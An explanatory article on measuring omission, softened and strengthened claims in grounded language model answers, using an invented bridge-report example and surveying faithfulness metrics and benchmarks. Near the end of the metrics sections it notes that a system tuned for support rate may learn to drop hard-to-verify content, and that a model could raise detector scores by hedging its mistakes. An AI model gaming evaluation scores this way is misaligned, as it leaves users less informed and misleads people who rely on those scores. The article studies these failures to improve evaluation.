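# Metrics for omission and hedging errors in grounded language model generation

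## How a grounded answer can depart from its source

In grounded generation, a language model answers a question or writes a summary from a text supplied with the request. The text lets the model go beyond the patterns it learned in training and deal with material its training data didn't contain, such as last week's meeting or a company's internal manuals. The supplied text is the source, whether it consists of retrieved passages, a single document or a transcript.

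The most common approach is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced. A search system retrieves passages that look relevant to the question, and a language model receives them with the question and writes an answer from them. Commercial systems are more complex, and Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a system to resemble them in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. In one configuration, it cuts documents into overlapping chunks of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and retrieves the eight chunks most similar to the question. A second model then reranks those eight, and only the best five go to the model that writes the answer. Some grounded systems don't search at all. The meeting assistants that Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues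 tested in *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) received the transcript of the meeting itself.

A grounded answer may include an invented figure, omit a fact the reader needs, or present a firm finding as tentative. Most automatic checks test whether the source supports each statement in the answer, so they can miss omissions and unwarranted hedging.

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. A bridge inspection report has four sentences:

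1. Inspectors found cracks in two of the eight beams.
2. Overloading caused the cracks.
3. The deck may need replacing within five years.
4. The bridge is closed to trucks until repairs are done.

A town official asks a grounded system what the inspection found and what follows for the bridge. All four sentences belong in the answer.

### Faithfulness, truth and failed retrieval

An answer is faithful when it matches its source, and factual when it matches the world. Suppose the inspectors blamed overloading for the damage to the beams, but the real cause was road salt. An answer that blames overloading is then faithful but false, while one that blames salt is true but unfaithful. *SCOPE* (2025) describes true but unfaithful content of this kind, which distorts important details of the input or adds information to it. The answer about salt is a bad one for someone who wants to know what the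 inspectors reported, even though it is true.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), an influential early paper, sorts unfaithful content by where it comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents terms from the source, as when one summary wrongly called a document's subject a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds something that is not in the source, such as a name or a year. Both categories describe content that appears in the summary, so the scheme does not cover facts the summary omits.

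Retrieval failure is a separate problem. If the search had returned only the first three sentences of the bridge report, an answer without the truck closure would omit nothing the model had received. The official would be just as badly informed, but the search would need fixing. In a real case from Leung and colleagues, someone asks what sentences a court gave two defendants, M. Cooper and Y. Nelson, and the system replies that Cooper got four years. The reply is correct but incomplete because the retrieved chunks did not include Nelson's sentence.

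*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In a retrieval failure, no retrieved chunk comes from the right context. In a packing failure, the evidence does not reach the final prompt. In a generation failure, the evidence is in the prompt but the answer is still wrong. Faithfulness, and omission as the term is used here, concern only generation failures, since the source is the text the model actually received. Better search does not necessarily reduce these failures. The analysis found that retrieval quality and answer quality did not rise together, possibly because more retrieved text makes it harder for the model to find and use the right part.

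### Claims and what follows from them

Comparing an answer with its source requires units smaller than a whole text, usually claims. A claim is one statement that a reader can check on its own. Here, each numbered sentence in the bridge report counts as one claim, although a stricter reader could split the first into "the bridge has eight beams" and "two of them have cracks".

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Inspectors found cracks in two of the eight beams" entails "some of the beams have cracks". The reverse does not hold, because "some" need not mean two. A text contradicts a claim if they cannot both be true, as with "none of the beams has cracks". A claim is neutral if the text neither entails nor contradicts it, as with "the cracks are deeper than a centimetre". Software that tests for entailment uses a looser standard than logic, and roughly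 counts a claim as entailed if a typical reader would think it very likely true given the text.

Much of that software was developed from collections of sentence pairs labelled by people. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced one of the best known. Annotators can disagree about these labels. For one example in that corpus, about a happy woman in a fairy costume, three annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction.

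The neutral category also includes both fabrications and true statements that go beyond the source. For example, an answer might add that heavy trucks wear out bridges faster than cars do, which is true but not mentioned in the inspection report. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) therefore defines a sentence as fabricated only if the document neither implies nor contradicts it and outside knowledge does not support it.

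With claims and entailment in hand, the standard scores are simple fractions. In general, precision is the share of what a system produced that is right, and recall is the share of what it should have produced that it did produce. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, applies both to grounded answers, using explanations of Formula 1 race strategy. The method breaks each explanation into claims and labels every claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable against the race data. For grounded answers in general, the two measures come out as follows:

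- Support rate (precision) = answer claims that the source entails ÷ all claims in the answer
- Coverage (recall) = source claims that belong in the answer and appear there ÷ all source claims that belong in the answer

The support rate is also called faithfulness or groundedness. The contradiction rate is the share of the answer's claims that conflict with the source. Both metrics start from the claims in the answer, while coverage starts from the source and requires a list of what the answer should include. Santillana could draw up a complete list because timing data record every pit stop and finishing position, but few other sources come with such a list.

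A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the certainty of a claim. The idea goes back to the linguist George Lakoff. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) recounts that his 1973 work challenged the view that sentences are simply true or false. Later work in the same line treats hedges as a way for speakers to show how committed they are to a statement. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) count "may" and "could" as hedges, and list verbs such as "suggest" and "appear" and attributions such as "according to" as other signals that a claim is tentative. They treat the certainty a claim expresses separately from whether it is true. The bridge report has one hedge, the "may" in its third sentence.

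### Four answers about the bridge

The official might receive any of these:

| Answer | What it states | Departure from the report |
|---|---|---|
| A | Inspectors found cracks in two of the eight beams. Overloading caused the cracks. The deck may need replacing within five years. | Omission |
| B | Inspectors found cracks in two of the eight beams. Overloading may have caused the cracks. The deck may need replacing within five years. The bridge is closed to trucks until repairs are done. | Softened claim |
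| C | Inspectors found cracks in two of the eight beams. Overloading caused the cracks. The deck will need replacing within five years. The bridge is closed to trucks until repairs are done. | Strengthened claim |
| D | Inspectors found cracks in two of the eight beams. Overloading caused the cracks. The deck may need replacing within five years. The bridge is open to trucks. | Contradiction |

Answer A has an omission, meaning that it leaves out a source claim that belongs in the answer. Every sentence in A is correct. A haulage manager who relied on it might guess from the mention of overloading that there was some restriction, but A states none, so the manager could well send trucks across. Whether a missing claim belongs depends on the question. If the official had asked only what caused the cracks, the second sentence alone would have been a full answer, and leaving out the closure would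 not have been an error.

Answer B softens the second claim, meaning that it states the claim with less certainty than the source does. The official now thinks the cause is uncertain, and might pay for a further investigation or delay enforcing the weight limit. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that a qualification can also correct an overclaim or keep a real limitation in view. But here the inspectors state the cause without qualification and nothing else in their report casts doubt on it, so the added "may" is an unsupported hedge.

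Answer C makes the opposite change. Its third claim is strengthened, meaning that the answer states it with more certainty than the source does. A budget officer would enter a new deck as a definite cost when the inspectors had only raised the possibility. The report neither entails nor contradicts "will need replacing", because the deck may or may not turn out to need it, so the relation is neutral.

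Answer D contradicts the fourth claim. Its reader sends trucks across a closed bridge, a mistake that A could also lead to, and both answers could do the same damage. D's error is easier to detect because anyone who compares D with the report will find a sentence that contradicts it, whereas A has no such sentence.

Answer C is hard to classify because the usual way to strengthen a claim is to leave something out. Belem and colleagues give a medical example. A radiology report offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation, among others, for extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone. When the language model Qwen3 (8B) paraphrased the sentence, it dropped the hedge and gave the disease as the explanation. This is an omission if we compare words, but not if we compare claims, because the paraphrase still includes a claim about what explains the space. That claim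 is stronger than the original, and a clinician who acted on it could start treating a disease that the radiologist had only suggested.

A dropped hedge therefore counts as a strengthened claim, and the word "omission" is best reserved for whole claims that go missing. Where the wording makes the difference less obvious, a simple test is whether the shortened sentence still follows from the original. If an answer drops "until repairs are done" from the fourth sentence of the bridge report, the remaining claim that the bridge is closed to trucks still follows. This is an omission, because the reader has lost a further claim about when the closure ends. If the answer drops the uncertainty from the third sentence, what remains does not follow, so the claim has been strengthened. Without this rule, annotators could count a single lost "may" twice, or under whichever heading they preferred.

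### Where published taxonomies put these errors

Leung and colleagues' paper of October 2025 contains one of the more detailed catalogues of RAG errors, with sixteen types across four stages: chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation. Omission falls under Incomplete Answer, which covers a response that is correct and comes from the documents "but misses critical details". Contradiction has no type of its own. The closest is Misinterpretation, which covers cases where the model misuses or misrepresents what it retrieved. No type covers a change of certainty. Answer C could be classed as Misinterpretation, and perhaps B too, but that type also includes quite different mistakes, such as a reply that gave a defendant's right of appeal instead of his sentence. Leung and colleagues do not claim that their list is exhaustive.

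Leung and colleagues had a judge model (a language model prompted to assess another model's output) sort the wrong answers from their own system. On DragonBall, a test set with questions on finance, law and medicine, it classified 17 of 832 errors in the English portion as Incomplete Answer and 178 as Misinterpretation. On CLAPnq, which has questions about Wikipedia documents, the figures were 51 and 607 out of 1,222. The Incomplete Answer shares, two percent and four percent, may understate omission because the scheme assigns each error to one stage of the pipeline. The missing sentence of Y. Nelson, for example, counts as a retrieval error, not an Incomplete Answer. The judge model's choice of error type also matched human annotators only 40.3% of the time. The instructions for deciding whether an answer was wrong cover key information, completeness and factual errors, but not how firmly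 the answer states its claims, so answers like B and C could have passed as correct and gone uncounted.

Repairs to the earlier stages did not eliminate omissions. After Leung and colleagues changed how their system split documents and let more chunks through, total errors on the DragonBall questions fell from 832 to 534, while incomplete answers rose from 17 to 26. The counts of incomplete answers are too small, and the classifier too imperfect, to show a trend. In *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026), which examined a different system, incomplete answers made up a much higher share, at 24% of the sample, ahead of retrieval misses at 19% and overclaiming at 4%. The measured rate of omission evidently depends a good deal on the system and on who classifies the errors.

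Other schemes have different gaps. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark for financial question answering in Korean, has four categories of fault for cases where the documents contain the answer: contradictory content, unverifiable content, irrelevant content, and refusal to answer. An answer that is correct but incomplete fits none of them. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places incomplete answers under failure to follow instructions. It also has a class called overconfidence, which covers too much certainty but not too little. One remedy it reviews is to prompt the model to add words like "likely" or "possibly", which would produce answer B if applied to the second sentence of the bridge report.

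Khairy and colleagues' eight categories also include strengthened claims but not omissions or softened claims, even though the scoring used to collect the failures penalized incomplete answers. Of the failures they collected from meeting assistants, 27.3% strengthened a claim through overconfident paraphrase, and another 13.4% did so by presenting a tentative discussion as a settled decision. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for locating hallucinations within a text, sorts the cases that detectors missed into categories, and its overgeneralization category combines changes of strength, scope and certainty.

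Translation research classifies these errors more neatly. The error inventory in *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026), a study of English and Greek, has one core category for omission, where the translation drops information, and another for modality, where it changes possibility, certainty, permission or obligation. Answer A would fall under omission, and B and C would both fall under modality, which covers increases and decreases in certainty.

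## What faithfulness scores count

To compute a faithfulness score, a program takes the model's answer, looks for support in the source, and turns the result into a number or a pass/fail verdict. Some programs use an entailment classifier to compare sentences, some split the answer into claims and check each one, and some ask a judge model for a single verdict on the whole answer.

### Entailment classifiers

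An entailment classifier takes a source text and an answer sentence and outputs a probability for each of three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. A program can score answer A from the bridge example by comparing each of the answer's three sentences with each of the report's four. It keeps each answer sentence's highest entailment probability and averages the three. Every sentence in A appears word for word in the report, so the average is close to 1.

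*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) recounts that SummaC, a method from 2022, combined entailment scores for pairs of sentences. This works poorly when an answer draws on several sentences at once. For example, "Overloading cracked two of the eight beams" fairly summarizes the report's first two sentences, but neither sentence entails it alone. A later detector, AlignScore, works on larger chunks of text, and another, MiniCheck, was trained on faulty examples that GPT-4 wrote for the purpose. Vectara's detector, HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

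The older benchmark for faithfulness metrics is *TRUE* (2022), which compared twelve of them on eleven datasets. Entailment classifiers did well, as did methods that generate questions from the output and check whether the source gives the same answers. *TRUE* defines a text as consistent if all the factual information it conveys is consistent with the source, so leaving out a fact cannot make a text inconsistent. To compare datasets with different labels, *TRUE* converted every label to either consistent or inconsistent. It grouped neutral claims with contradicted ones, and it counted summaries that experts had rated from 1 to 5 as consistent only if every expert gave a 5. *TRUE* argued that coarse labels were more useful while text generators were still at an early stage. It predates ChatGPT, and researchers now mostly test detectors on the output of later models, whose errors can be harder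 to spot.

### Checking claim by claim

FActScore (2023) breaks long answers into short factual claims and scores the share that a reference text supports. RAGAS, an evaluation tool for RAG systems, applies the same idea to grounded answers. A language model lists the claims in the answer and checks each one against the retrieved text. The score is the share of claims that pass.

*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent version for medicine. A language model first turns the answer into three-part claims such as "ibuprofen", "may cause", "GI bleeding". A checker then compares each claim with the retrieved passages. It should label the claim Entail if at least one passage explicitly supports it, Contradict if at least one explicitly states the opposite, and Neutral otherwise, whether the passages are relevant but incomplete or unrelated to the claim. The support rate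 is the share of all claims in the answer that are labelled Entail, and the contradiction rate is the share labelled Contradict.

Every claim gets exactly one label, so one minus the contradiction rate equals the support rate plus the share of neutral claims. Ji and colleagues had the medical model Meditron3-8B answer questions from MedQuAD, a set built from US National Institutes of Health websites. GPT-4.1, used as the checker, labelled 83.1% of the model's claims as entailed, 12.0% as neutral and 4.9% as contradicted. A reader who saw only the contradiction rate might assume that the passages supported 95.1% of the claims.

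The line between neutral and contradicted also depends heavily on the checker. MedRedQA, another of the test sets, has questions that members of the public posted on Reddit. For the generator Med-Qwen2-7B on this set, GPT-4.1 labeled 48.0% of claims contradicted and 31.4% supported, which leaves about 21% neutral. For the same generator, GPT-4o labeled 5.6% contradicted and 12.7% supported, which leaves about 82% neutral. Given identical claims and evidence from MedRedQA, the two checkers chose the same label only 32.1% of the time. They agreed 96.2% of the time on PubMedQA, whose questions come from research abstracts.

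Ji and colleagues call the contradiction rate the "hallucination rate". Other researchers use the term for the share of answers that contain any unsupported content, including neutral claims. Two systems with the same published hallucination rate may therefore differ a good deal in how much of their output the sources support.

MedRAGChecker can also look up a claim in a medical knowledge graph, a database of known relations between drugs, diseases and side effects. In one example, the text checker gave "Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections" an entailment probability of 0.93. The graph links aspirin to Reye's syndrome in such children, which lowered the combined score to 0.18. The correction applies only when the entailment probability is high and the graph score is very low, which happened for 12.3% of the claims that the system could link to the graph. This is a sensible precaution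 in medicine, but it makes the score depend partly on whether a claim is true, whereas a pure faithfulness score depends only on whether the source supports the claim.

How finely the program splits an answer also affects its score. Ji and colleagues inspected 50 sets of claims from their smaller extraction models. Twelve split a fact into redundant pieces, eight merged separate facts, and three included a claim that was not in the answer. Ji and colleagues consider the redundant pieces harmless because a checker can still verify each one. But each piece adds to the denominator of the support rate. If the first sentence of answer C were split into two claims, "the bridge has eight beams" and "two of them have cracks", C's support rate would rise from 3/4 to 4/5 without any change to the answer.

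With each sentence as one claim, the bridge answers score as follows:

| Answer | Departure from the report | Support rate | Contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Omission | 3/3 | 0/3 |
| B | Softened claim | 4/4 | 0/4 |
| C | Strengthened claim | 3/4 | 0/4 |
| D | Contradiction | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Answer A gets full marks however a checker treats hedges. Answer B gets full marks if the checker accepts that a definite statement entails its hedged form: if overloading caused the cracks, it is also true that overloading may have caused them. A checker that took "may have" to mean that the cause is in doubt could reject the claim, and B would drop to 3/4. Answers C and D have the same support rate and differ only in contradiction rate. The error in C is neutral, so its support rate is 75%, but one minus its contradiction rate is 100%.

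Tools that use the same method can still score the same text differently. Ji and colleagues ran their own system, RAGAS and RAGChecker on one model's answers to a set of consumer health questions. The support rates were 82.5%, 74.9% and 70.8%, respectively. On research questions from PubMedQA, the rates differed by only about two points. RAGAS does not report a contradiction rate, so its users cannot tell from its score whether an error is C's kind or D's.

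### One verdict from a judge model

A judge model can also read the source and the whole answer and return a single verdict, such as "consistent" or "inconsistent". One widely used prompt for this comes from FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark. A strict judge that made no mistakes would pass A and B and fail C and D. The verdict does not depend on how anyone splits the text, but a long answer with one error gets the same verdict as one that is wrong throughout.

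A yes-or-no verdict suits deployed systems, which can fall back on another strategy when an answer fails. *Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) defines versions of precision and recall for comparing methods that generate an answer and predict whether it is faithful. Recall here describes how well the method works, not how much of the source the answer covers.

Tamber and colleagues compared the main approaches on four sets of human-labelled summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty summaries a method flags and the share of sound summaries it passes. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows some of the results, including those on FaithBench, the hardest of the four sets.

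| Method | Unit it checks | Average of four sets | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Whole summary | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Claim | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o, RAGAS prompt | Claim | 73.0% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o, FACTS Grounding prompt | Whole summary | 76.6% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini, FACTS Grounding prompt | Whole summary | 75.0% | 68.8% |

The FaithBench figures are low partly because *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses articles whose summaries had caused popular detectors, including HHEM, to disagree. The figures therefore show how methods perform on difficult cases, but are weak evidence of their accuracy on everyday ones.

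Splitting summaries into claims helped HHEM but had no obvious effect on GPT-4o. Bao and colleagues, who grouped the human labels differently, found a clearer benefit. RAGAS with GPT-4o had the best balanced accuracy of any method they tried, at 62.3%, while GPT-4o reached 56.2% and 52.2% with two single-verdict prompts. But when they scored the same RAGAS run sentence by sentence, its score fell to 49.96%, no better than guessing. They suggest that RAGAS overlooks individual statements that need checking. A claim-level tool can flag the right summary but the wrong sentence, even though locating errors is much of the reason for splitting a text into claims.

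The judges in these comparisons are models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that a plain judge model was competitive with more elaborate detectors on RAG answers, contrary to some earlier reports, and that every detector they tested still had ample room to improve.

### FaithJudge and the leaderboards

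FaithJudge, introduced by Tamber and colleagues, gives the judge model worked examples from FaithBench, which has ten summaries of each article, each by a different language model. People have marked the errors in all of them. To assess one summary, the judge receives the other nine along with the marked passages, the kind of error in each, and references to the article. It then labels the tenth as consistent or inconsistent with the article.

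With o3-mini as the judge, this raised balanced accuracy on FaithBench to 84.0%, from 68.8% for the best method without such examples. The judge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with clear errors (a detection rate of 81%) and 27 of the 203 sound ones (a false-alarm rate of 13%). More examples led it to flag more summaries, which improved detection and slightly increased false alarms. Balanced accuracy also rose on other tasks, for example from 81.6% to 85.4% on questions answered from retrieved passages.

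FaithJudge needs human-marked answers to the same source. It therefore suits a leaderboard, where many models work on a fixed set of documents, but a company with a new internal manual has no such examples. Tamber and colleagues use it to rank models on 511 sources for summaries, question answering and business descriptions. Their November 2025 poster lists hallucination rates for selected models, from 6.26% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. These rates count whole responses and include invalid ones, such as a summary that says nothing meaningful about the article, so an extreme omission could count against a model. An answer like A would not, since it is a sensible summary of three quarters of the report.

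Vectara also runs an older leaderboard, launched in 2023, that relies on HHEM. On ten models, its ranking ordered 16 of the 45 pairs differently from the human labels, compared with six for FaithJudge's ranking. About two years after the launch, Vectara rebuilt the older leaderboard with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. It kept HHEM as the detector, in a commercial version. Using FaithJudge would have required marked summaries for each article.

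At the relaunch, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Several models known for stronger reasoning did worse, including Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6% and GPT-5 at more than 10%. The instructions limit each summary to 20% of the original's length, so models have to leave out most of the text. The hallucination rate covers only the articles a model agreed to summarize. A separate answer rate measures how often it refused, but no published figure measures whether the summaries kept the important facts. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's rate may be low because the model is careful or because its summaries contain less to get wrong, and the hallucination rate alone cannot distinguish the two.

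### When the source supports part of a claim

Some claims are only partly supported because they combine more than one statement. If an answer says that inspectors found cracks in two beams and that road salt caused them, the report supports only the first half. Splitting the sentence solves this, because the first claim then passes and the second fails.

Splitting does not help with the third claim in answer C. The "may" in the report gives some support to "will need replacing", but not enough. MedRAGChecker's checker can add a note to a Neutral label that the evidence is insufficient rather than irrelevant. The note does not affect the support rate, so the exaggerated claim about the deck counts the same as a claim with no basis in the report.

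FaithBench has two labels for such in-between cases. Annotators used "benign" for additions that common knowledge or reasoning supports, such as giving the president's first name when the article has only the surname. They used "questionable" where people might reasonably disagree about whether there is an error, such as when a train delay of 2 hours 45 minutes becomes "almost 3 hours".

People found these cases hard to judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, annotators reached 0.749 for clearly sound and clearly faulty summaries. Agreement was 0.679 with benign cases as a third class, and 0.582 with questionable cases as the third class and benign ones counted as sound. Some of this agreement came from a second round, after annotators discussed their differences. In the first round, it could be as low as zero.

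FaithJudge had similar trouble. It flagged 38 of the 67 questionable summaries and 34 of the 84 benign ones. When Tamber and colleagues added "benign" as a third label, the judge applied it to only 10 of the 84 benign summaries and labeled 51 of them consistent. They went back to two labels. On this evidence, a judge model can tell clear errors from sound text reasonably well, but its verdict on a partly supported summary is close to arbitrary. A graded faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence unless someone has checked the middle of the scale against human ratings.

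### What the test sets label

Developers train and tune detectors on labelled examples, so it matters which errors have a label. Four test sets are typical:

| Test set | What annotators could label | Omission | Change of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUMP (2022) | Wrong action, person or thing, circumstance, or reference | No label | No label |
| RAGTruth (2024) | Evident or subtle conflict; evident or subtle baseless information | No label | No label; "subtle conflict" is closest |
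| FaithBench (2025) | Questionable, benign or unwanted content | No label | No label; one example under "unwanted" |
| TRIVIA+ (2026) | Supported, contradicted, not mentioned, supplementary | No label | No label |

None of the four datasets has a label for omission. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark faulty stretches of text in nearly 18,000 responses, and the FaithBench annotators did the same with summaries, so neither group could mark a sentence that was missing. TRIVIA+, which Chen and colleagues built from questions with long reference texts, labels each sentence of the answer. Its "not mentioned" label is for statements in the answer that the source does not mention, which is the reverse of omission. Chen and colleagues also checked 24 benchmarks, including their own, for seven desirable properties, such as natural errors, human labels and long sources,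 but did not include labels for missing content among the seven.

In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) asked people to insert one error into a faithful summary with as small an edit as possible. For 196 of the 889 summaries, the writers could introduce any error they liked, and only five of these edits fell outside the predefined error types. This suggests that people who set out to make a summary unfaithful mostly change what it says. Changing "may" to "will" would probably count in *BUMP* as a wrong action, the same error type as edits that change what happened altogether.

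Changes of certainty are sometimes counted under broader categories. FaithBench's instructions give "The Earth was believed flat" becoming "The Earth was flat" as an example of unwanted content. RAGTruth's "subtle conflict" covers wording with different implications or severity, which could include an altered hedge. The FaithJudge poster gives a clearer example, in which a news story described a chemical as "reportedly carcinogenic" and the language model Grok-3 called it "carcinogenic" in a summary. The judge flagged the change and gave the altered certainty as a reason. So some detectors can catch strengthened claims at least sometimes, but these test sets can't be used to calculate how often, because they don't label this error separately. The FaithBench and poster examples both involve a lost hedge, as in answer C, and neither covers an added one.

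These labels are also used to build scoring tools. Vectara trained the open version of HHEM partly on RAGTruth, and FaithJudge includes labeled examples from FaithBench and RAGTruth in its prompts. Niu and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Llama-2-13B, on their own labels and found it competitive with prompted GPT-4. The annotators who produced the labels were looking for faulty text in the answer, so there is little reason to expect these tools to detect omissions.

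A high score on errors added deliberately to a test set is weak evidence that a detector will work on real answers. Chen and colleagues report that a detector trained on HaluEval, where a language model had produced hallucinations on request, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 99.6% on that set. The same kind of training gave only 66% to 69% on benchmarks with naturally occurring errors. Deliberate errors can also be difficult to detect when people write them by hand. The metrics Ma and colleagues tested did worse on BUMP, which contains such errors, than on earlier benchmarks of machine-written summaries.

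Some recent labelling rules explicitly exclude incomplete and hedged answers from what counts as hallucination. The two examples here involve questions checked against a known correct answer, not a retrieved text. A labelling prompt in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) classes vague, incomplete or non-committal answers as incorrect but not as hallucinations. The guidelines for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, treat a wrong answer expressed with uncertainty or hesitation as an ordinary error, and annotators applied that rule with very high agreement. The distinction is reasonable, since a hedged mistake does not mislead readers the way a confident fabrication does. But if a developer trains a detector on such labels and uses it as the only check, a model could improve its score by hedging its mistakes.

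## Why omissions and softened claims pass these checks

Answers A and B from the bridge example get full marks for support, although A leaves out the truck closure and B casts doubt on a cause that the inspectors stated outright. Both errors pass because the checks test only whether the source supports what the answer says, so a more accurate checker would give the same marks.

### The argument step by step

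The support rate is the share of the answer's claims that the source supports. A source claim that the answer leaves out is not counted in either the numerator or the denominator. If the source supports every claim in an answer, deleting some of them leaves the rate at 100%. An answer that consisted only of "The deck may need replacing within five years" would score 1/1, the same rate as a complete and correct answer that scored 4/4.

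Leaving things out can even raise the support rate. If an answer makes n claims and the source supports s of them, deleting one unsupported claim raises the rate from s/n to s/(n − 1), as long as s is not zero. Answer C's rate would rise from 3/4 to 3/3 if it dropped its sentence about the deck, but the budget officer would then hear nothing about the deck. Deleting the truck closure from C would lower its rate to 2/3, but only because the unsupported claim would make up a larger share of the remaining claims. If every claim in an answer were supported, the same deletion would leave the rate unchanged. Developers who tune a system for a high support rate may therefore teach it to drop whatever is hard to verify.

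A contradiction check is more lenient still. It also passes neutral claims such as C's, so it catches only D.

Softened claims pass because of what words like "may" and "might" mean. On the standard account, "might A" is true if A holds in at least one situation the evidence leaves open. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) also describes an alternative account, on which "might A" requires only that A has more than a trivial probability.

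If the bridge report is the evidence, its statement that overloading caused the cracks is true in every situation the report leaves open. There is at least one such situation, so "overloading may have caused the cracks" is also true. The probability account gives the same result, because a claim that is certain has far more than a trivial probability. The reverse step, from "may" to "did", is invalid under both accounts. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) includes both steps in a test of logical reasoning. It classes the step from "It is established that the Earth's climate is changing" to "There's a chance" that it is as valid, and the step from a possibility to a certainty as invalid.

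A checker that applied this logic without a single mistake would pass every claim in answer B.

### Reversing the test

A program can also run the check in reverse, testing whether the answer entails each claim in the report rather than whether the report entails each claim in the answer.

Answer A does not entail the truck closure, because it never mentions trucks. Answer B does not entail that overloading caused the cracks, because "may have caused" leaves room for another cause. Answer C entails all four report claims. Its claim that the deck will need replacing entails the report's weaker claim that it may, just as "caused" entailed B's "may have caused" in the earlier check. Answer D says that the bridge is open to trucks, which contradicts the closure.

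| Answer | Departure from the report | Answer claims that the report entails | Report claims that the answer entails | Direction that flags it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Omission | 3/3 | 3/4 | Answer to source |
| B | Softened claim | 4/4 | 3/4 | Answer to source |
| C | Strengthened claim | 3/4 | 4/4 | Source to answer |
| D | Contradiction | 3/4 | 3/4 | Both |

Neither direction is enough alone. Checking from source to answer misses A and B, and checking from answer to source misses C.

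The reverse score equals coverage here because all four report claims belong in the answer, which is unusual. If the question were only what caused the cracks, "Overloading caused the cracks" would be a complete answer but would score only 1/4 against the whole report. The reverse check therefore needs a list of the claims that belong in the answer, while the forward check needs only the answer and the source.

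The two scores together cannot show what kind of error occurred. A and B both score 100% in one direction and 75% in the other. A has one claim fewer, but if it adds a harmless sentence such as "Some of the beams have cracks", it scores 4/4 and 3/4, the same as B. Similarly, an answer that softened the claim about overloading and strengthened the claim about the deck would score 3/4 both ways, the same as D, without contradicting anything. The contradiction rate would separate that answer from D, but it is zero for both A and B. To tell A from B, a checker has to find the answer claim that deals with the same matter as the missing report claim, if there is one, and compare how certain the two claims are.

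### What readers take "may" to mean

The argument so far uses "may" in its logical sense, but readers usually infer more from the word. Linguists use the term "implicature" for a meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it. *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) gives the common example of "some", which logically means at least one and possibly all. In conversation, people often take it to mean "not all", because a speaker who knew that all the beams had cracks would normally say so.

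Words for likelihood form a similar scale. *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (2016), drawing on work by the linguist Laurence Horn, ranks "very likely", "likely" and "possible" from strongest to weakest. A writer who chooses a weak word suggests that they can't vouch for a stronger one. "Overloading may have caused the cracks" therefore suggests that nobody is sure.

*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) makes the same point about fact-checking systems that translate claims into formal logic. "Tariffs for France will go up 10%" entails "tariffs for France will possibly go up 10%". But people who read only the second statement infer that the tariffs might not go up, which the first doesn't support. Chan and colleagues call content misleading if it is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported.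 By that definition, answer B is misleading, even though the report entails every sentence in it.

One proposed remedy is to have a language model list the inferences readers would probably draw from a claim. A logic-based checker would then test each inference, and the claim's score would be the share that pass. For answer B, the list would probably include "something other than overloading may have caused the cracks". The report rules that out, so B's score would fall.

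They did not test this proposal, and it has a flaw for grounded answers. Answer A correctly repeats that the deck may need replacing. Readers will infer that it may not need replacing, which is a fair reading of the report but does not strictly follow from it. A checker that accepted only strict logical inferences would mark down a faithful sentence. Chan and colleagues recognize that people reasonably infer "may not" from "may", and they warn against rejecting such inferences when the knowledge base itself is hedged. One solution would be to expand the source in the same way as the answer, and count an inference against the answer only if readers wouldn't also draw it from the source.

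Readers may also take a grounded answer as a report of what the source says. "Overloading may have caused the cracks" is a claim about the bridge, and it is true if the inspectors are right. Adding "the report says that" makes it a false claim about the report, which says that overloading did cause the cracks. Most grounded answers leave out "the report says", but an official who asks what the inspection found will probably read the answer as if it included those words. A judge model could reach opposite verdicts on B depending on whether it is prompted to check if the claim is true given the report or if the report says it.

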